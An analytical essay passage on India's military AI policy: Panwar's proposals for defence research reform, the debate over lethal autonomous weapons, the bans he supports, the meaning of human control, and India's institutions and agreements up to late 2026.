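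Lieutenant General Dahiya, another Indian officer, holds the opposite view from Sawhney, that soldiers decide wars. Some Chinese scholars would agree. The Takshashila Institution quotes Wang Ronghui, formerly associated with the PLA's armoured forces academy, who accepts that machines make fighting more efficient but thinks winning takes human initiative and creativity. The hand-to-hand fighting in the Galwan valley also fits Dahiya's view, since algorithms would have been little help to the men there once it began.

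Galwan is a poor guide to a larger war, though. In a long campaign, the side that could replace its drones every week would have an advantage that courage would not offset, so China's factories would matter more than its research papers. The terrain would hinder both armies. *Military Theory System with Chinese Characteristics*, another Shiv Nadar University study, treats the geography, command structure and population of Tibet and Xinjiang as particular problems for the PLA.

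Panwar has no known published forecast of a war with China. He expects AI to bring a revolution in military affairs, which puts him closer to Sawhney than to Dahiya on whether the technology matters, but he could hold that view without expecting India to be defeated quickly. India could also lose without a full war. The Chinese advances of 2020 led to more than four years of negotiation. Better soldiers would not have prevented this if they had arrived after the Chinese, but earlier warning might have. A cheap program of the kind Rana described could provide that warning long before India matched China in robots or research spending.

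## What does Panwar want India to do, and what has India done?

Rana's warning program was cheap and came from a single corps. In the 2018 monograph, Panwar tried to explain why India's official system for developing defence technology had produced so little military AI, and criticised almost everyone in it.

DRDO runs the government's defence laboratories, including the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Bengaluru. The centre dates from 1986, so a late start can't explain India's position. Panwar complained that DRDO delivered poorly and was hardly accountable to the soldiers who would use its products. It reports to the defence ministry, so a general who dislikes a prototype can refuse it but can't replace the team that built it. Many Indians share the complaint. The air force formed its first Tejas fighter squadron in 2016, 33 years after the government approved the aircraft.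 DRDO's record with missiles is much better, but AI depends more than missiles do on regular contact with users. A program that recognises enemy vehicles needs correcting whenever the enemy changes its camouflage, and soldiers in the field are the first to notice the mistakes.

Panwar thought private firms had no incentive to take risks. If a company builds a targeting program at its own expense, the army is its only likely customer, and the army may take years to decide and then buy something else. Universities had the ability, but the procurement rules left them out. The rules suit a company that can deliver 500 radios on a fixed date, which a computer science department is not equipped to do.

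The Services were not asking for AI, as its absence from the ministry's 2018 roadmap suggested. This is Panwar's most damaging criticism, because laboratories and firms respond to orders, and without orders for AI a more efficient DRDO would have built better versions of other things.

### Putting the Services in charge

Panwar wanted industry and universities to do the research, the Services to lead it, and the ministry to support them. The partners would jointly fund innovation centres inside universities, where much of the work would take place.

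Under this model, if the army wanted software to find new Chinese shelters in satellite pictures of Ladakh, officers would define the problem, supply the pictures and explain which errors mattered most. Researchers would build a first version, and a firm would turn it into a product that a brigade headquarters could use and somebody could repair. Joint funding would reduce the firm's risk and give the army a reason to take part, since people tend to take more interest in a project they are paying for.

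This arrangement makes secrecy difficult. Professors build careers by publishing, but the army would not want the PLA to learn which shelters its software had missed. A centre could train its first models on commercial pictures and move later work to a closed network, but the army would then need its own engineers for that work.

A deeper problem is that Panwar gave the lead to the organisations he had just criticised for not wanting AI. An army can't direct research well if few of its officers can tell a sound proposal from a bad one. Panwar recognised that the army was short of technical specialists, and singled out the Directorate General of Information Systems, which manages its software. Indian officers usually change posts every two or three years, so one who has just learned how a model fails may leave to command a regiment. The changes in recruitment, training and promotion that he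 called for in his April 2018 lecture therefore have to come early. Without them, university centres would probably produce good research that the army didn't know how to use.

### Autonomous weapons "on a war footing"

Panwar wanted India to develop LAWS "on a war footing". He wanted to spare soldiers on two and a half fronts, and he didn't think a treaty would keep such weapons out of other countries' hands. He argued that the major powers would not sign a ban, and that if they did, nobody could check whether they were complying.

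Checking is difficult because a drone that needs human approval may already search an area, identify a tank and track it by itself before sending a request to its operator and waiting. A programmer can make it fully autonomous with a trivial change that removes the wait. An inspector could see the drone request approval on Monday, and the army could load different software on Tuesday. Panwar returned to the point in his chapter in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, where he wrote that an outside observer may be unable to tell how autonomous a weapon is.

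The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently is a partial counterexample to his prediction about the major powers. The United States, Russia, China and India have all joined it, but armies had little need for those lasers. None of the four has joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which armies do find useful, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave it because they feared Russia. Autonomous weapons look more like mines in their usefulness to armies, so the record mostly supports him. Even without the largest armies, though, the mine treaty has reduced production and trade, so a ban that some countries ignore can still be useful.

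The argument that removing the approval step is trivial also weakens Panwar's case for urgency. If the change is that easy, India could build weapons that require approval and remove the step only if a war made that necessary, losing very little by waiting. Panwar could answer that the change is easy to program but hard to use well, since an army would have to test the altered weapon and train with it beforehand. That is a reasonable answer, but if it is right, a ban is somewhat easier to check, because foreign intelligence services can sometimes see tests and exercises.

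His case is strongest for these weapons' sensors, navigation that survives jamming, and software that recognises vehicles, because they would be useful whether or not a person approves the shot, and India can't add them quickly after a war begins.

### The case for a ban, and his replies

Advocates of a ban say that machines can't reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians or judge proportionality (the balance of civilian harm against military advantage). DRAS, an Indian defence studies site, similarly says that these judgements depend on context and human intention, while AI only recognises patterns. Advocates also object that it is unclear whom a court should punish when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people.

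In his fullest reply, from 2024, Panwar says that a person makes the legal judgement in advance. Whoever describes the target to the weapon and sets limits of time and place is responsible for ensuring that an attack within those limits is lawful. This works well for a warship in open sea over the next ten minutes, but less well for "any vehicle in this valley until morning", because herders may arrive at midnight, when the person who judged the attack proportionate is no longer watching. His reply therefore depends on tight limits, which an army under pressure will want to loosen.

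Panwar endorsed the view that a machine can't be an agent, so responsibility for a mistake always stays with the people who develop and use it. But a criminal court usually needs proof of intent or recklessness to convict them. If the engineers tested the weapon properly and the commander followed the manual, the court may be unable to convict anyone. States could partly solve this by agreeing to pay compensation regardless of fault.

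Panwar also warned against treating soldiers' lives as less valuable than civilians' lives. He argued that autonomy can be a responsible use of AI if it keeps soldiers out of danger. He thought campaigners underrated military values, and that most armies' own standards protect civilians far more than fear of the law does. This is in tension with his view of treaties, because he trusted armies to restrain themselves but not to honour a ban. He might say that armies restrain themselves when it suits them, for example because an unpredictable weapon kills their own men. But that argument doesn't cover cases where breaking the rules would bring an advantage.

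Reliability is a more practical difficulty. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned from pictures of forests and then misidentified vehicles in a desert. An Indian model trained on images from the plains of Punjab could fail similarly in Ladakh. Panwar recommends testing weapons rigorously before they enter service. He is right, but testing isn't enough, because testers can't reproduce everything an enemy might do to fool a weapon.

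### The bans he came to support

By 2024 Panwar himself wanted to prohibit some weapons, either by treaty or by national decision. His list has three entries:

- Fully autonomous nuclear weapons, because a malfunction would be catastrophic and a person should be accountable for their use.
- Weapons that go on learning after deployment in the functions that select and attack targets, because they can turn into something that nobody has tested.
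- Fully autonomous weapons that seek out people, as opposed to tanks, radars or ships.

This substantially qualifies "on a war footing", although it leaves most LAWS permitted. He acknowledged the arguments against each ban. Some strategists see an automatic nuclear response as the ultimate deterrent, every weapon is unpredictable to a degree, and he said the moral objection to weapons that target people appears weak. He still supported a ban on these weapons, to protect the rule of distinction and the spirit of the Martens Clause, the principle that humanity and public conscience protect people where no treaty does.

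Panwar's own objection about inspectors applies to all three. A government can hide whether a drone targets tanks or men as easily as it can hide whether the drone needs permission to attack. He therefore hopes mainly for self-regulation, which is plausible for the nuclear and learning weapons because an accident would also hurt their owner. Self-interest is a weaker safeguard against machines that target infantry, because an army might find them very useful.

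The chapter also leaves unclear how the list applies to the robot sentry Panwar proposed in 2018. If the sentry fired without approval, it would be a fully autonomous weapon aimed at people, which he would now ban. But he also classes static sentries as purely defensive, and rates fully autonomous defensive weapons as medium risk.

For weapons that are not banned, his safeguards would apply at every stage from project approval to deployment. One of his models was the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires realistic testing for all such weapons and senior approval for the more dangerous ones. Shanahan, who served with him on the Track-II team, also proposed five tiers of risk in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2024). Panwar suggested that governments negotiate class by class, starting with the least risky systems, because talks that treat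 all LAWS as one category had made no progress. This might produce some early agreements, but they would cover the weapons that worry people least.

His scheme covers armed conflict but leaves "grey zone" operations, those between peace and open war, for later work. This is a surprising gap for an Indian author. Panwar wrote that such operations take place only in international waters and space, since land borders are sacrosanct. The LAC is an exception, because China's advances there in 2020 were a grey-zone operation on land. He named accidental escalation as the main danger in the grey zone, and India faces that danger every day along the LAC.

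### What India has built since 2018

The defence ministry set up a task force on AI in February 2018, led by Natarajan Chandrasekaran, the chairman of the Tata group's holding company. Panwar's IDSA article had appeared only days earlier, too late to have been the cause. In 2019 the ministry followed the task force's advice and created the Defence AI Council and the Defence AI Project Agency. The defence minister chairs the council, which sets direction, and the ministry's top official for defence production heads the agency, which oversees projects. The ministry set aside a billion rupees a year for those projects, about $14 million at the time, which is far less than the price of one modern fighter jet.

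In July 2022 the ministry launched 75 military AI products at once. The number matched the 75th anniversary of independence, which suggests it was chosen in advance. Indian Masterminds, a news site, credits DRDO's AI centre with leading more than 75 initiatives. Neither figure is enough to assess Panwar's complaint about delivery, which would require a count of the systems that units use and depend on.

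The Services have since taken a larger role. Pubby (2026) reported in the *Economic Times* article *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare* that Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff, the joint staff of the three Services, had drawn up a common AI policy. The policy formally accepts LAWS, alongside drone swarms, AI-powered cyber operations and predictive battlefield analysis, and calls for close work with industry and universities.

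On 27 October 2026 the Indian AI company Sarvam announced an agreement with the same headquarters. Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026) says it will run for five years. Sarvam will build and support applications for all three Services, which will share the company's underlying models, according to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). The work includes finding targets and combining data from many sensors, and it will run on Indian-controlled infrastructure. The arrangement addresses the worry about relying on a Chinese model, though India is probably accepting a weaker model in return. The agreement is only a memorandum of understanding, so its value will depend on the orders that follow.

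Vajiram & Ravi's *Indian Army's AI Roadmap*, a summary for civil-service candidates, describes plans for a new AI laboratory at the directorate that Panwar criticised and a task force to handle training, data sharing and procurement. By 2021 the army had already opened an AI centre at the Military College of Telecommunication Engineering, which Panwar once commanded.

The table compares his proposals with what India had done by late 2026. A match doesn't mean he caused the change, since many other Indians were asking for the same things.

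| Panwar's proposal | Adopted? | What India did, and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The Services should ask for AI | Yes | AI is in the 2025 capability roadmap and has its own joint policy. |
| The Services should lead | Partly | The joint staff wrote the policy and signed the Sarvam agreement, but ministers and civil servants head the two bodies of 2019. |
| Industry should do research | Partly | Since 2018 the ministry's iDEX scheme has given start-ups grants that they must match. DRDO remains a major developer. |
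| Jointly funded centres inside universities | Partly | DRDO has 15 centres at universities and technical institutes. They answer to DRDO, whereas he wanted the Services in the lead. |
| More technical specialists | Partly | The army has a centre and plans a laboratory. Neither gives an officer a career in AI. |
| LAWS "on a war footing" | In policy | The policy accepts LAWS. India also operates the Israeli Harop, which Panwar counts as fully autonomous, but it bought that weapon abroad. |

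Some Indian specialists are still dissatisfied with the links between universities and industry. In *AI Thrust Areas for Defence*, a paper for the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies, Ojha (2026) urged India to encourage these links, nearly eight years after Panwar did. Ojha also listed domestic chip production among the gaps, a problem that campus innovation centres are unlikely to solve. Joshi, in *AI in Modern Warfare*, recommends closing the gaps selectively, with priority for weapons that let India exploit an opponent's weaknesses. That seems more realistic than trying to match China in every area.

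### What "human control" means in the new policy

At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Lieutenant General Vipul Singhal, a deputy chief of the army staff, said that India must institutionalise human control "not as a slogan, but as law", Rediff's *AI in Defence* reported. Officers on an industry panel at the summit agreed that AI should not make decisions independently, according to Samvada World's *AI as India's Next Force Multiplier*.

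A policy issued a month later accepts LAWS while retaining "meaningful human oversight". The two positions are compatible only under some definitions of control. If control means that a person approves each attack, a weapon that attacks without further human intervention breaks the rule. Most LAWS would comply if control means that a person chose the target description beforehand, as Panwar proposes.

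"Oversight" could also mean that an operator watches the weapon and can stop it. In his 2024 chapter, Panwar counts such supervised weapons as fully autonomous, because an operator can't reliably intervene in a fast and confusing battle. By his standard, India could satisfy its own policy with weapons that nobody effectively controls once they are in the air.

Abroad, India has supported discussion but resisted a treaty. In December 2023 it was one of four countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on LAWS, which mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In October 2026 an Indian delegate told the Assembly that India had co-sponsored its first informal exchanges on military AI, held that June. Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026) also quotes the delegate on a "domestic framework" for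 judging whether defence AI is trustworthy. The framework dates from 2024, and its principles include reliability, safety and transparency. It is close in spirit to the national rules Panwar wants responsible armies to adopt in their own interest.

An opinion article in the Deccan Herald argues that India should go further and push for binding rules to reduce miscalculation. These would include a human veto over a system's actions and agreed standards for recording what it did. Panwar's point about inspectors applies to the veto, which an army could switch off. Records are more promising because, if a drone crossed the LAC and fired, logs that both governments had agreed to keep might help them find out whether anyone had ordered it, provided each was willing to show its logs to the other.
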